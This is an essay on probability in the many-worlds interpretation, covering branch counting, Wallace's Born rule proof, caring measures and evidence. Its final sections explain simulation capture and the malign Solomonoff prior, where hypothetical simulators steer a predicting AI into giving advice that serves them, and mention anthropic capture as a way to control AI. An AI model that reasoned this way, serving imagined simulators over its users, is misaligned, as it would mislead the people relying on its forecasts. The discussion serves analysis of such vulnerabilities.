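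Greaves gives several reasons why the number of branches is not well defined. Decoherence defines the branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can greatly change their number while hardly affecting the total weight of those in which Alice sees "up". The number also depends on how much detail we include. If the branches are too coarse, a single one will contain both a live cat and a dead cat, and if they are too fine, they will interfere with each other and stop behaving like separate worlds. Many divisions in between are equally good. Splitting is also continuous, because much of it depends on the positions of particles, which vary continuously. Weights don't have this problem, because the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole.

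Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he no longer necessarily endorses, compares a branch counter with a man who says he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. The man can't do anything to bring this about, so all his choices will depend on his other preferences. The branch counter is even worse off, because the number of branches doesn't exist, unlike the number of atoms in a person's body.

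Some philosophers and physicists are still trying to defend branch counting. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja defends a rule called Indexed Branch-Counting for an observer's beliefs about which branch they are in. He argues that the rule makes these beliefs more accurate, and that the supposed vagueness of the number of branches does not make it incoherent. Because the rule disagrees with the Born rule, Khawaja regards its success as a problem for the Everett interpretation.

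Saunders has tried to bring the two into agreement by dividing the state into branches of equal amplitude and counting those. In Alice's case, one of the three equal branches would be "up" and two would be "down", so the count agrees with the Born rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that neither quantum mechanics nor Saunders's own account of probability implies that branches of equal amplitude should count equally. The symmetry argument was supposed to show that they should, so counting in this way does not replace that argument.

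*Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) also aims to replace the Born rule with a count. It proposes that, as branches keep splitting after a measurement, the number of universes containing a result becomes proportional to the result's squared amplitude. Someone who already thinks that each universe matters equally would then have a reason to care about weight. But this requires a definite number of universes, and *Against Many Worlds* (2026) notes that supporters of the Everett interpretation admit that counting branches is not mathematically well defined. The most natural way to count also gives the wrong probabilities.

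The vagueness may be a problem for Wallace too. The physicist Adrian Kent, an early critic of branch counting, argues that it is incoherent to lay down exact axioms about branches that have no exact boundaries. He also describes imaginary universes whose branches do have exact weights, and argues that a rational agent there could ignore the weights when making decisions. Wallace accepts that his model is more precise than the world it describes. He says that real agents can follow the Born rule approximately, whereas no real strategy comes close to caring about the number of branches.

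This is a good answer to someone who wants to count branches. But Price distinguishes counting from another kind of egalitarianism, which holds that every result with some weight should matter to Alice, without assigning numbers to how much. On this view "up" and "down" both matter, and there is no further fact about how much. The vagueness of branches is not a problem for this view, because it makes no claim about how many there are. But it gives Alice much less guidance than the Born rule does in deciding whether to sign the form.

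### Whether the weights have to matter

The philosopher David Albert has proposed a deliberately silly rival to the Born rule. Alice could multiply the weight of each branch by her own mass there, reasoning that there is more of her where she is fatter. This sounds uncomfortably like Greaves's explanation of why larger amplitudes matter.

Wallace rejects the rule because it puts Alice in conflict with her successors. Suppose that "up" and "down" have equal branch weights and Alice weighs 60 kg. A bet that pays 3 on "up" is then worth 1.5 to her. If the winner gained 30 kg, Alice would give "up" 90/150 of her concern, and the bet would be worth 1.8. Alice therefore wants the winner to overeat and the loser to diet, though neither of them sees any point in it. She might hire minders to make them do it. Wallace admits that people sometimes have conflicts like this with their later selves, such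 as when they ask a friend to stop them ordering a third glass of wine. But branching happens constantly, and an agent who was always in conflict with her successors could not carry out a plan.

Price's objection is harder to dismiss, because it starts from values that many people have. If Alice's successors are all real, she is distributing goods among a group of people, and we don't usually think it is right to make one person suffer badly so that others can gain a little. Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. A hospital offers to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it, with a small risk that he will lose both legs, and he would accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will really copy his whole body and take a leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price would now be much less willing to accept, and learning that the other ward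 was in a branch with a very low weight would not reassure him. He might also buy lottery tickets in an Everettian world, accepting a small loss for most of his successors to make sure that one of them wins the jackpot.

Wallace replies that the Born rule allows for most of this. An agent who is horrified by suffering can assign it a very low utility and will reject most such trades. The only real conflict is with an agent who refuses to let any successor suffer, however tiny its weight, because that refusal violates the continuity axiom. Even then, one could give suffering an infinitely negative utility and keep the rest of the theory.

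This does not cover everything that Price has in mind. He could leave $1,000 to each of his seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal shares, although no child gets less under the unequal split. If more money is always better for whoever gets it, no weighted sum of the children's utilities is higher for the equal shares. Wallace could include "while the others got more" in the description of the seventh child's share. He does something similar for a student who would like to study history in one branch and physics in another, treating "history, as a result of the split" as a different reward from plain history. But he warns that decision theory could not get started if the value of every reward depended on how it came about.

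Greaves has suggested that justice is not at issue, because all the people who gain or lose are Alice. Price answers that decision theory doesn't depend on who "me" is, as the deathbed case shows. He thinks that choosing by the Born rule is one possible preference about the quantum state as a whole, and that an agent with a different preference is not mistaken about anything.

Price also asks why a low weight should make suffering less important. In a single world, we can ignore a very unlikely victim because we are confident he will never exist. But Alice knows that all her successors will exist, and Price doesn't see why his concern for someone should depend on how much of that person there is.

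The philosopher David Papineau has argued that ordinary probability has the same problem. People want a coin to land heads, not merely to be likely to land heads, and there is no generally accepted explanation of why they should choose the act that makes heads more likely. Wallace agrees that the usual theory assumes this without proof, and says that Everettians can prove it. Price thinks the comparison is unfair. In his view, people assign probabilities in order to decide what to do when they don't know what will happen, just as they draw maps to find their way to water, so it is no mystery that they use them for this purpose. Alice does know what will happen, so she needs some other reason to be guided by the weights.

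Greaves accepts the Born rule but doesn't think the proof compels anyone to. Deutsch's version assumes that Alice doesn't care how a device measures the spin. One device might measure it directly and produce two branches. Another might link the particle to a second system with three equally weighted results, and treat one as "up" and two as "down". A branch counter would agree that "down" has a weight of 2/3 with the second device but would give it 1/2 with the first. Greaves doesn't think it would be fair to call this irrational if the number of branches were well defined. Wallace's later proof derives indifference between the devices instead of assuming it, but it relies on branching indifference, which the branch counter would also reject.

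Greaves therefore treats the Born rule as close to a basic principle, and supports it by pointing out how hard it is to find a coherent rival. We already accept something similar about self-interest. A man can consistently not care about his future self. People like him tend to die out, but that won't matter to him because he doesn't care about his future. Similarly, people who ignore weights will tend to die out in the branches with high weights, but that won't matter to them because they don't give those branches extra importance.

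More recent criticism has also focused on the axioms. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) considers whether the axioms can be defended by their results. We can't say that agents who follow the Born rule do well in most branches, because "most" needs a measure, and using the Born measure would be circular. *Against the Principle of "State Supervenience"* argues that without some prior notion of probability, an Everettian has no reason to judge acts only by the physical states they produce. The equal-amplitude step depends on this axiom, so the objection applies even to the simplest case.

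*A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) starts from weaker assumptions than Deutsch and Wallace do. The Born rule follows only as a special case, and in other cases an agent may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, Steeger and Read (2025) report that supporters of the Everett interpretation agree that chance should come from principles about uncertain belief but can't agree on how, while critics call every such attempt circular. Steeger and Read themselves start with what an Everettian should be certain of.

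Wallace's proof establishes that the Born rule is the only consistent way to weight branches for an agent who wants to treat branching much like a gamble. Alice is such an agent if she cares about what happens within each branch, has no further views about how good and bad results are spread across branches, and wants to agree with her later selves. Most people who came to believe in many worlds would probably want to keep choosing much as they do now, so the proof gives them a strong reason to follow the Born rule, though it gives Price no reason to approve of the operation.

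### Copies within a single branch

The same argument doesn't fix the weights of ordinary copies, such as a million runs of a program on computers in one world, and Wallace's unpublished paper helps explain why. He imagines a universe that repeatedly splits into a definite number of parts with no amplitudes, which is also a fair description of a program copied from one computer to another. The erasure argument still works there, and it implies that the two results of a two-way split have equal weights.

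Now suppose that the universe splits into heads and tails, and the heads part then splits again. The first split gives heads a weight of 1/2. But once the records are erased, the final state is the same as after a single three-way split with two parts labelled heads, which gives heads a weight of 2/3. The axioms require both answers. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with the order in which a program is copied, and Wallace concludes that no strategy can satisfy the axioms in a universe that often splits like this.

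Amplitudes prevent the contradiction. If the heads and tails branches start with equal weights and the heads branch splits again, each of the resulting branches has less weight than the tails branch. Yudkowsky could not find a similar rule for computers, where starting a program on a second machine does not make it run less on the first.

An agent could also escape the contradiction by caring about how many copies there are. If it adds up its copies' gains, a reward for heads is worth twice as much after heads has split, whatever the order of the splits. Wallace says one can close this loophole but leaves the demonstration as an exercise for the reader. His best argument against caring about numbers is that branches have no definite number, but we can usually count the computers running a program.

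His other arguments are also weaker for agents that can be copied or simulated. He assumes that branches never merge, but an operator can merge two identical programs by deleting one. He also accepts that conflict with one's later selves would not be irrational if splitting were rare. Someone who copied himself and forced the copy to do a dangerous job would, he says, be callous but not irrational.

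So even an agent who accepts the Born rule still has to decide how to value copies within each branch. Suppose that the "up" branch, with a weight of 1/3, contains a million identical runs of a program, and the "down" branch, with a weight of 2/3, contains one. We can give an hour of happiness either to every run in the "up" branch or to the single run in the "down" branch. If the value of the runs adds up, the "up" branch has the stronger claim:

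1/3 × 1,000,000 ≈ 333,333 against 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67

If identical runs count only once, the comparison is 1/3 against 2/3, and we should choose the "down" branch. Both calculations use the Born rule's factors of 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule does not favour either calculation.

The view that identical copies add nothing may, however, undermine the argument for the Born rule. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a LessWrong post, raises this worry about a view it calls Ignore-Copies. On this view, making an exact copy of a happy experience does not increase the amount of happiness, because there is no well-defined number of physical copies of an experience. The Alice who sees "down" splits in two, and after the erasure the two resulting Alices may have exactly the same experiences. If the second adds nothing, Alice has no reason to count them separately, and "up" and "down"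 each have a weight of one half again.

One can answer that a branch's weight does not depend on how many copies it contains. The "down" branch has a total weight of 2/3 however finely we divide it and however many Alices we then find in it. Someone who ignores the number of copies because it is undefined can therefore still take weights into account, since they are well defined.

This answer is not available to people who instead ignore copies because they think an experience either occurs or doesn't, and that repeating it adds nothing. An Alice whose branch has a weight of one in a billion has her experiences just as fully as any other Alice, so these people would have to treat all results with nonzero weight alike. But practically every possible course of experience occurs in some branch whatever anyone does, so hardly any choice would affect which experiences occur. To avoid this conclusion,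 they would have to care about how much of an experience there is, and then explain why a larger amplitude increases that amount when running the same experience on a second computer does not.

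## Whether a caring measure can account for evidence

We use probabilities to judge what our observations support, as well as to guide choices. Suppose Alice measures the spins of 1,000 particles, each with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down", and gets about 500 "ups". If quantum mechanics describes a single world, this result supports it, because the theory made a number near 500 very likely. If every outcome happens in some branch, the theory implies that all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records (about 10³⁰¹) occur, so Alice's record was certain to occur somewhere, as was every other record, including one with no "ups" at all.

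The branch weights seem to help, since branches with between 450 and 550 "ups" have about 99.9% of the total weight. (These branches also contain about 99.9% of the records, but only because the amplitudes are equal. If "up" had a weight of 0.9, most records would still contain about 500 "ups", but nearly all the weight would belong to records with about 900.) If weights measure caring, however, Alice should care far more about the successors who see between 450 and 550 "ups" than about the others. This gives her a reason to arrange good things for them, but it does not obviously give any of them a reason to believe quantum mechanics.

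In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves distinguishes the problem of accounting for evidence from the practical problem of how to choose, and argues that anyone who has solved the practical problem can also solve the evidential one.

### From preferences to learning

Suppose Alice is undecided between two theories and gives each a probability of 0.5. One is a many-worlds theory on which "up" has a weight of 0.9. The other is a single-world theory on which "up" has a chance of 0.3. She measures one particle. An obvious way to learn from the result is to ask how likely each theory made it that somebody would see it. The many-worlds theory made both results certain, so its new probability is

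after "up": 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

after "down": 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.59

Either result makes Alice more confident of many worlds. After 1,000 measurements, any record would favour many worlds over a single-world theory with even chances by a factor of 10³⁰¹. Greaves calls this rule Naive Conditionalization and rejects it because of this consequence.

The alternative depends on what Alice's preferences are about. In ordinary decision theory, an act assigns a consequence to each way the world might be. For Greaves, an act assigns a consequence to each history, which is one complete path through a world. A world without branching contains one history, and a branching world contains many. If Alice's preferences among such acts obey the usual axioms, they determine a set of weights on histories. These combine her doubts about which theory is true with her caring measure over the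 branches of each many-worlds theory:

weight of a theory and a result together = probability of the theory × chance or branch weight of the result

"Many worlds and up" gets 0.45, "many worlds and down" gets 0.05, and the single-world theory gets 0.15 with "up" and 0.35 with "down". Suppose Alice can bet on the theories with a bookmaker, and they cancel the bets unless she sees "up". Before the measurement, she already prefers to bet on many worlds at any odds better than one to three, because 0.45 is three times 0.15. Learning from "up" means keeping this conditional preference, which gives many worlds a probability of 0.75. After "down", its probability is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. So "up" now supports the many-worlds theory and "down" counts against it, just as if 0.9 were a chance.

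If Alice didn't keep her conditional preferences, she would lose money. Suppose she bets by these weights beforehand but plans to follow the naive rule afterwards. She sells a bookmaker a ticket for 12.5 cents that pays $1 if there are many worlds, and they agree to cancel the sale if the result is "up". If the result is "down", he sells the ticket back to her for 58 cents. She has then lost 45.5 cents whichever theory is true, and a side bet on "down", at odds she considers fair, can spread the loss over both results. Greaves admits that nobody could settle such bets without the help of a trusted god, and that losing money may not be a sign of bad beliefs. A second argument therefore uses accuracy instead of money. If Alice decides in advance how to respond to each result, and tries to make her successors' beliefs as accurate as possible, giving most weight to the successors she cares about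 most, the best rule is again to keep her conditional preferences.

*Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold 2008) develops this into a general account of evidence that does not assume in advance that many worlds exist. An agent treats repeated trials as exchangeable if the order of results makes no difference to her. The paper's main result, as *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?* (March 2023) summarises it, is that such an agent will come to concentrate her weights on hypotheses close to the frequency she observes. Suppose Alice begins with her weights spread evenly over every possible value for "up" between 0 and 1. After 5 "ups" in 10 trials, 95% of her weight is on values between 0.23 and 0.77. After 500 in 1,000, it is on values between 0.47 and 0.53. This happens whether she thinks of these values as chances or as branch weights.

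The theorem applies to every observer with every record, so it cannot show that Alice will see a typical record. Her successors see at least 900 "ups" in branches with a combined weight of about 10⁻¹⁶¹. These successors follow the same rule, become sure that "up" has a weight of about 0.9, and reject a true theory.

March points out another gap. Alice can use the theorem to draw conclusions about branch weights, but it doesn't show that these weights are the squared amplitudes. One could instead weight branches by the number of socks in them. Unless something connects the weights to the amplitudes, many-worlds quantum mechanics makes no prediction about frequencies, and no frequency can support it. It isn't enough for Alice to notice that the weights and squared amplitudes have matched in every experiment so far, because she still couldn't infer what the theory implies about experiments nobody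 has done. She needs either the decision-theoretic argument of Deutsch and Wallace or the Born rule as an extra postulate.

Dawid and Thébault (2014) object that this argument would require someone in a branch with strange statistics to keep betting by the Born rule despite the data. They consider Greaves and Myrvold's approach compatible with the evidence but doubt its scientific value. March answers that the argument only covers what people should expect if many-worlds quantum mechanics is true. Someone who sees 900 "ups" where the theory gives "up" a weight of one half can become less confident in the theory, unless she started out certain of it.

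### Whether caring can support a belief

The step from preferences to learning works only if Alice has conditional preferences to keep. *One world versus many* (Kent, 2009) describes several agents who may not have them. One mainly wants her best-off successor to do as well as possible. Another ranks bets by how well the median successor does. An advantage of this rule is that she never has to say how much better one reward is than another.

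Suppose there are three branches of equal weight, A, B and C. The second agent is choosing between two bets. The first pays 0 in A and 3 in B, and the second pays 1 in each. If both bets pay 0 in C, their medians are 0 and 1, so she takes the second. If both pay 5 in C, their medians are 3 and 1, so she takes the first. Her preference about A and B depends on what happens in C. When she later discovers that she isn't in C, she has no earlier preference about A and B alone to keep, so she has no rule for learning from the discovery. Greaves and Myrvold's axioms exclude her as irrational. Kent calls this dogma, because her aim is clear and she pursues it consistently.

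He also imagines a multiverse containing a machine with a red button. Whenever someone presses the button, several copies replace their universe, differing only in the number that the machine prints on a tape. The laws of nature assign no weights to the copies, not even equal ones, but some inhabitants believe that they do. If the machine prints only 0s and 1s, then after 1,000 presses there is a universe for every possible tape. If the inhabitants learn as Greaves and Myrvold recommend, those whose tape is 70% 1s will conclude that "1" has a weight of about 0.7, and those whose tape is 30% 1s will conclude that it has a weight of about 0.3, even though there are no weights.

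A defender can reply that no method of learning finds the truth if the truth isn't among the options. The inhabitants could therefore consider the theory that the copies have no weights. To learn anything about this theory, they need a caring measure over the copies, and the theory doesn't provide one. Suppose Ann cares equally about the two copies made by each press, while Bob is fond of 1s and cares nine times as much about the copy that gets a 1. Both compare the theory with a rival on which there is only one universe and the machine prints 0s and 1s with equal chances. They have the same information, including a tape with 500 of each, and differ only in how much they care about each copy. For Ann, the tape supports the two theories equally. For Bob, it counts against the weightless multiverse by a factor of about 10²²², because 0.9⁵⁰⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰⁰ is smaller than 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ by that factor.

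This is awkward for the account, because evidence about physics should not depend on anyone's fondness for a number.

Greaves and Myrvold can exclude people like Bob from quantum mechanics only if there is just one reasonable way to care about branches. Price denies that there is just one, since he regards the Born rule as one possible preference among others. He also argues that Wallace's axioms take a notion of likelihood for granted. An Everettian already has one such notion, the one behind the naive rule, but it makes every result that can happen equally and maximally likely and is useless for learning.

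Kent credits the philosopher David Albert with a more general objection. A reason to act as though the world were a certain way does not show that the world is that way. For example, treating every gun as loaded is sensible, but this is not evidence that any particular gun is loaded.

Greaves replies, much as Papineau did, that critics apply a double standard, since ordinary chance has the same problem. Kent responds by suggesting that a single-world theory could do without chances and instead predict that no description of the data will be much shorter than the data themselves. If 1,000 tosses of a supposedly fair coin gave 990 heads, about 80 binary digits would be enough to record them, so the prediction would be false and the theory would need replacing. A many-worlds theory can't make this prediction about all its branches, because some of them contain such records.

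The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an objection that Greaves takes seriously. Physicists often rely on measurements made before they were born, and Maudlin asks why their beliefs now should depend on how much somebody at the time would have cared about them. Part of the answer is that caring and belief should at least be consistent, and the betting argument shows that they are. But Greaves also points out that an observer who has not yet seen a result can be uncertain about which branch she is in and can match her beliefs directly to the branch weights, so her beliefs do not have to come from anyone's caring.

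### Doubt after the measurement

Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, holds that the period of uncertainty after a measurement and before the observer looks at the result is essential to evidence in a branching universe. Lev Vaidman illustrates this uncertainty with a thought experiment in which Alice takes a sleeping pill before the measurement, and her assistants carry her to one room if the result is "up" and to another if it is "down". When she wakes, she can wonder which room she is in before she opens her eyes.

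Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll derive the Born rule for self-locating beliefs of this kind. They assume that Alice's belief about a result should not depend on what happens to the rest of the world, as long as nothing happens to her or to the equipment that records the result. Suppose that "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes and that a separate screen shows a heart or a diamond. In the first arrangement, the heart goes with "up" and the diamond with "down". In the second, they are the other way round. The two arrangements differ only in the screen as far as the spin detector is concerned, so "up" has the same probability in both. They differ only in the detector as far as the screen is concerned, so the heart also has the same probability in both. Therefore

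P(up) = P(heart) in the first arrangement = P(heart) in the second = P(down) in the second = P(down) in the first

and each result has a probability of 1/2. If the amplitudes were unequal, swapping the symbols would change the amplitude of the heart, and the second step would fail. Sebens and Carroll deal with such cases by dividing the larger branch into equal parts, much as Deutsch and Wallace do.

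Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman use symmetry and locality instead. If a particle's state is spread equally over three distant places, with a detector at each, then by symmetry Alice should give each place a probability of 1/3. If people at two of the places switch off their detectors, the only results left are "found here" and "not found here" at the third. But nothing people do far away should affect what happens at the third place, so the probability of "found here" is still 1/3, as the Born rule requires, rather than 1/2.

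If either derivation works, the evidence problem has a fairly ordinary solution. Before looking, Alice is 99.9% confident that her record contains between 450 and 550 "ups", and when she looks, she updates in the usual way. It doesn't matter that she usually looks before she has had time to be uncertain. Greaves suggests that a rule that works for any delay, however short, should also work when there is no delay.

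Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that reason does not require any particular degree of belief in cases of pure self-location. Freya's question about whether she is the copy in the blue room or the green room is such a case, because both copies exist in the same world and no process placed Freya in one of them. Adlam also counts an observer's place among quantum branches as pure self-location. By contrast, when someone wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, their question is about what the world is like, though it looks like a question about location. A biological process woke them at one time rather than another, and we can study that process.

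In pure cases, as Armstrong also argued, betting can't show which beliefs are correct. Suppose that experimenters make five copies of a woman, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and keep them unconscious for a year while feeding them in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each bets on her own number. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, which wins for two of the five. If they care about copies in proportion to body mass, and their masses match their numbers, they should all bet on 10, because that copy has 10/18 of the total mass. Once they have chosen an aim, they have nothing left to learn by experiment. With an ordinary die, by contrast, a gambler who wants to win as much money as possible must still find out whether the die is fair. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, purely self-locating probabilities are a caring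 measure.

Symmetries don't determine the values either. A needle dropped onto floorboards as wide as the needle is long has about a 64% chance of crossing a crack if every angle is equally likely, but a 50% chance if every distance it could span across the boards is equally likely. The right answer depends on how people drop the needle, and we can check by dropping it many times. Sebens and Carroll, and McQueen and Vaidman, identify real symmetries in the process that creates the branches. But Adlam objects that no further process places Alice in one branch rather than another, so there is no such process for the symmetries to apply to.

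Unlike repeated drops of the needle, Alice's 1,000 results give a definite answer only if we first decide whose records to count, because every possible record belongs to one of her successors. Schwarz defends a principle that would decide this. Unless we have unusual evidence, we should treat the cases we observe as a random sample of all cases, and so expect an outcome to degree 0.9 if, according to a theory, it occurs in 90% of them. An Everettian who adopts this principle must measure the 90% by the cases' weight rather than their number. Adlam can object that nobody drew the sample, but we expect tomorrow's sunrise to resemble the ones we have seen even though nobody drew those at random from all sunrises either.

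### Swords and dragons

A caring measure over all possible worlds faces the same problem on a larger scale. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi distributes his concern over many kinds of worlds and then says that he "updates" on how orderly this one looks. A reader asked what updating could mean, since he had given up probabilities. Matolcsi replied that a good policy for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them is to get a sword only after seeing a lot of dragons. Updating, in this sense, means following the part of the policy that applies to what one has seen.

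Suppose you care equally about a world with dragons and a world without them. In the first, 99% of people have seen a dragon, and in the second nobody has. A sword costs 1 and is worth 10 to anyone in the world with dragons. Buying one changes the value of your policy by

if you have seen a dragon: 0.5 × 0.99 × (10 − 1) ≈ 4.5

if you have not: 0.5 × 0.01 × (10 − 1) − 0.5 × 1 ≈ −0.46

You should therefore buy a sword only if you have seen a dragon. The weights on the two worlds are still equal, but the people who have seen no dragons have a weight of 0.005 in one world and 0.5 in the other. A Bayesian would reach the same ratio of one to a hundred by updating.

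Matolcsi treats real evidence in a similar way. He considers 80 years without a nuclear war fairly good evidence that such wars are rare. Some people object that if they were common, most of us would be dead and unable to notice. But he expects civilisation to recover from a nuclear war, so people who live after one have as much influence on the distant future as people who have avoided one, and he sees no reason to ignore them.

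This works well as an account of how to act on evidence, including in Alice's experiments. She can adopt a policy of relying on quantum mechanics if she sees about 500 "ups" and looking for another theory if she sees 900. It works less well as an account of expectation. If a sword were worth 1,000 instead of 10, you should buy one even if you had never seen a dragon, although you would hardly expect to meet one. Looking only at the ratio of one to a hundred removes the effect of the stakes, but if the weights are only degrees of caring, this ratio compares how much you care about two groups of people. Someone who cared a hundred times as much about the world with dragons would get a ratio of one to one from the same observations.

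The difference matters most when we ask why we should expect an orderly world tomorrow. Some possible worlds are orderly until tonight and chaotic afterwards. People in these worlds have seen exactly what we have seen, so a single entry in the policy covers them and us. No observation made so far can favour one kind of world over the other, so what we should do depends entirely on how much we cared about each kind at the start. People whose worlds are about to become chaotic also share the track record that Matolcsi cites, in which assuming simple physical laws has worked very well and always predicting the most dramatic outcome would often have been wrong.

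Bayesians are in much the same position, because their expectations about tomorrow also depend on a prior that they can't justify by observation. But a Bayesian who expects chaos and wakes to an ordinary morning has made a bad prediction, whereas someone who prepared for chaos because they care mainly about chaotic worlds has made no prediction that the morning could contradict. Their preparations were meant to help people in those other worlds, and may have done so.

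Adlam's argument suggests that if every possible world exists and we treat them all as one large world, even a question about tomorrow's weather becomes a question of pure self-location. It rains on some of the people who share our present evidence and not on others, and a forecast can only express how much the forecaster cares about each group. Someone who believes that only one world is actual can avoid this conclusion and still care about the other possible worlds. For example, a UDT agent that pays Omega can still be right or wrong about the rain.

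## How simulations can manipulate a predicting AI

People who ask an AI for a forecast want to know what will happen in their own world. An AI that forecasts by predicting what it will observe may be answering a different question, because copies of it may be running elsewhere, and whoever runs them controls what they observe.

Simulation capture exploits this difference. A system reports what it will most probably observe after each possible decision. Outsiders who want to influence the decision run many copies of the system, all with the same memories and the same question. They show a copy a good result if it recommends the decision they prefer, and a bad result otherwise. The original can't tell itself apart from the copies, so it calculates that it is probably one of them and predicts what they will see. It therefore reports that the outsiders' preferred decision will turn out well,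 and the people who rely on it take its advice. The outsiders don't have to send anything into the original's world, and may even live in another universe, as long as the original can work out that they exist and what they would do.

Matolcsi's 2024 essay illustrates this with an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that honestly tries to predict the results of decisions. Neighbouring aliens are demanding territory, and humanity asks the Oracle how likely its President would be to approve of the outcome ten years after going to war, and ten years after giving in. Humanity would normally be expected to win, and the demands are burdensome and unjust, so war looks better. But the Oracle reasons that simulating a lone Oracle facing a momentous decision takes little compute, and that it is probably in such a simulation. Human values are unusual among civilisations and the aliens' values are more common,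 so the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show a satisfied President to any Oracle that recommends giving in. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will approve of giving in, and humanity hands over the territory.

To put numbers on the story, suppose that the real President would approve of war with a probability of 95% and of giving in with a probability of 10%. There is one real Oracle and there are a million simulated ones, and the simulators always show disapproval after war and approval after giving in. An Oracle that thinks it is equally likely to be any of them will calculate

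P(approval, if war) = (0.95 + 1,000,000 × 0) / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.00000095

P(approval, if giving in) = (0.10 + 1,000,000 × 1) / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.9999991

Predicted approval for the right choice falls from 95% to about one in a million, and for the wrong choice it rises from 10% to almost 100%. Once humanity has given in, there is still a 90% chance the real President will regret it.

The simulators could change the advice with far fewer copies. With one real Oracle and one simulated one, the forecasts are already 47.5% for war and 55% for giving in. This Oracle recommends giving in once its probability of being simulated passes about 46%.

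The Oracle has not lied or malfunctioned, since if all 1,000,001 Oracles make the same forecast, at least a million of them will see it come true. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but thinks that the simulators have produced only the sentence it heard. Requiring the Oracle to assume that humans are as real as it is would not solve the problem, since simulating everyone on Earth would still be worthwhile for simulators who could gain control of a universe's future. Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability at all, because much more depends on the real decision than on the simulated ones.

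The idea began as a way to restrain AI. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways that its simulators would reward, and people might use this to control it. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls it anthropic capture.

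Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), treats the same mechanism as a security hole. Suppose designers tell an AI to serve whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives, intending this to refer to its programmers. A distant superintelligence could simulate so many similar AIs that it would become the most probable cause of the keystrokes. Yudkowsky calls this *probable environment hacking*, and it depends on the AI trying to model distant superintelligences. He credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with noticing the problem.

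### Short programs in place of many copies

Christiano's version is the best known. He argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", as nostalgebraist (2024) recounts in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. This prior, also called the universal distribution, weights programs by their length to predict how a stream of data will continue, much as Müller's bit model does.

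Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument with a variant of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The variant keeps Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. The shortest program for a task may thus work by running a different system, which may lack the safety features of the first.

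Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a certain woman will type. One program simulates our universe and then picks out her keyboard. The laws of physics may take few bits to describe, but picking out one keyboard in a whole universe takes many. Another program simulates a different universe with very simple laws. Life evolves there, and the inhabitants simulate our universe and copy what the woman types to a place in their own world that is easy to pick out. If the second program is shorter, it has more weight. The inhabitants can copy her typing faithfully for years, then write something false when somebody is about to base an important decision on the prediction. This deception doesn't make the program longer, because the inhabitants devise it themselves and the program specifies only their universe and where to read the data.

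Program length matters here in the way that the number of simulations matters in Matolcsi's story. Each bit saved doubles a program's weight, so a detour that is 20 bits shorter than the direct program has 2²⁰, or about a million, times its weight. One simulation in such an easily described place would distort the Oracle's forecast as much as a million ordinary ones. Matolcsi considers the two arguments essentially the same and finds his own easier to follow. He admits that in an infinite universe the ratio of simulated to real Oracles is undefined, so the Oracle would need some measure like Solomonoff's.

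*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) identifies a flaw that leaves even an ideal method of prediction open to this attack. Wyeth previously thought that if the best possible reasoning shows that simulators are about to intervene, perhaps we should believe it. The flaw is that the Solomonoff prior leaves out something we know, which is that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. The prior does not assume that it is running on a computer, so it does not favor a computer over the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as the source of its data. Every hypothesis must therefore use bits to specify that the data come from a device that someone uses to make decisions.

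Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants only want to influence decision makers, so a program that describes their universe already contains much of this specification. Wyeth compares this reasoning to an argument for God in which it would be surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, unless a thinking being had made the universe and taken an interest in others like itself.

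In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai compares the two descriptions part by part:

real Predictoria: laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + location of the planet

simulated Predictoria: laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + location of the simulation

If both universes have the same laws, the totals should be about equal. Adversaria can then outweigh the one real planet by running a trillion simulations. Wyeth denies that they would have a trillion times the weight of one. Their combined weight depends on how many bits it takes to specify each simulation's location. If every location in Adversaria takes 80 bits, each simulation adds as much weight as the first. But if the simulators put one at a landmark that takes only 10 bits, it has 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, times the weight of any of the others, and the rest add almost nothing.

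### Where the Oracle is and what its simulators want

The Oracle first concludes that it is probably simulated. It can't check this by looking around. As Schwarz points out in *Integrating centred information* (2026), we can perceive that there is a red wall ahead, but not who or when we are, because photoreceptors respond the same way wherever and whenever light hits them.

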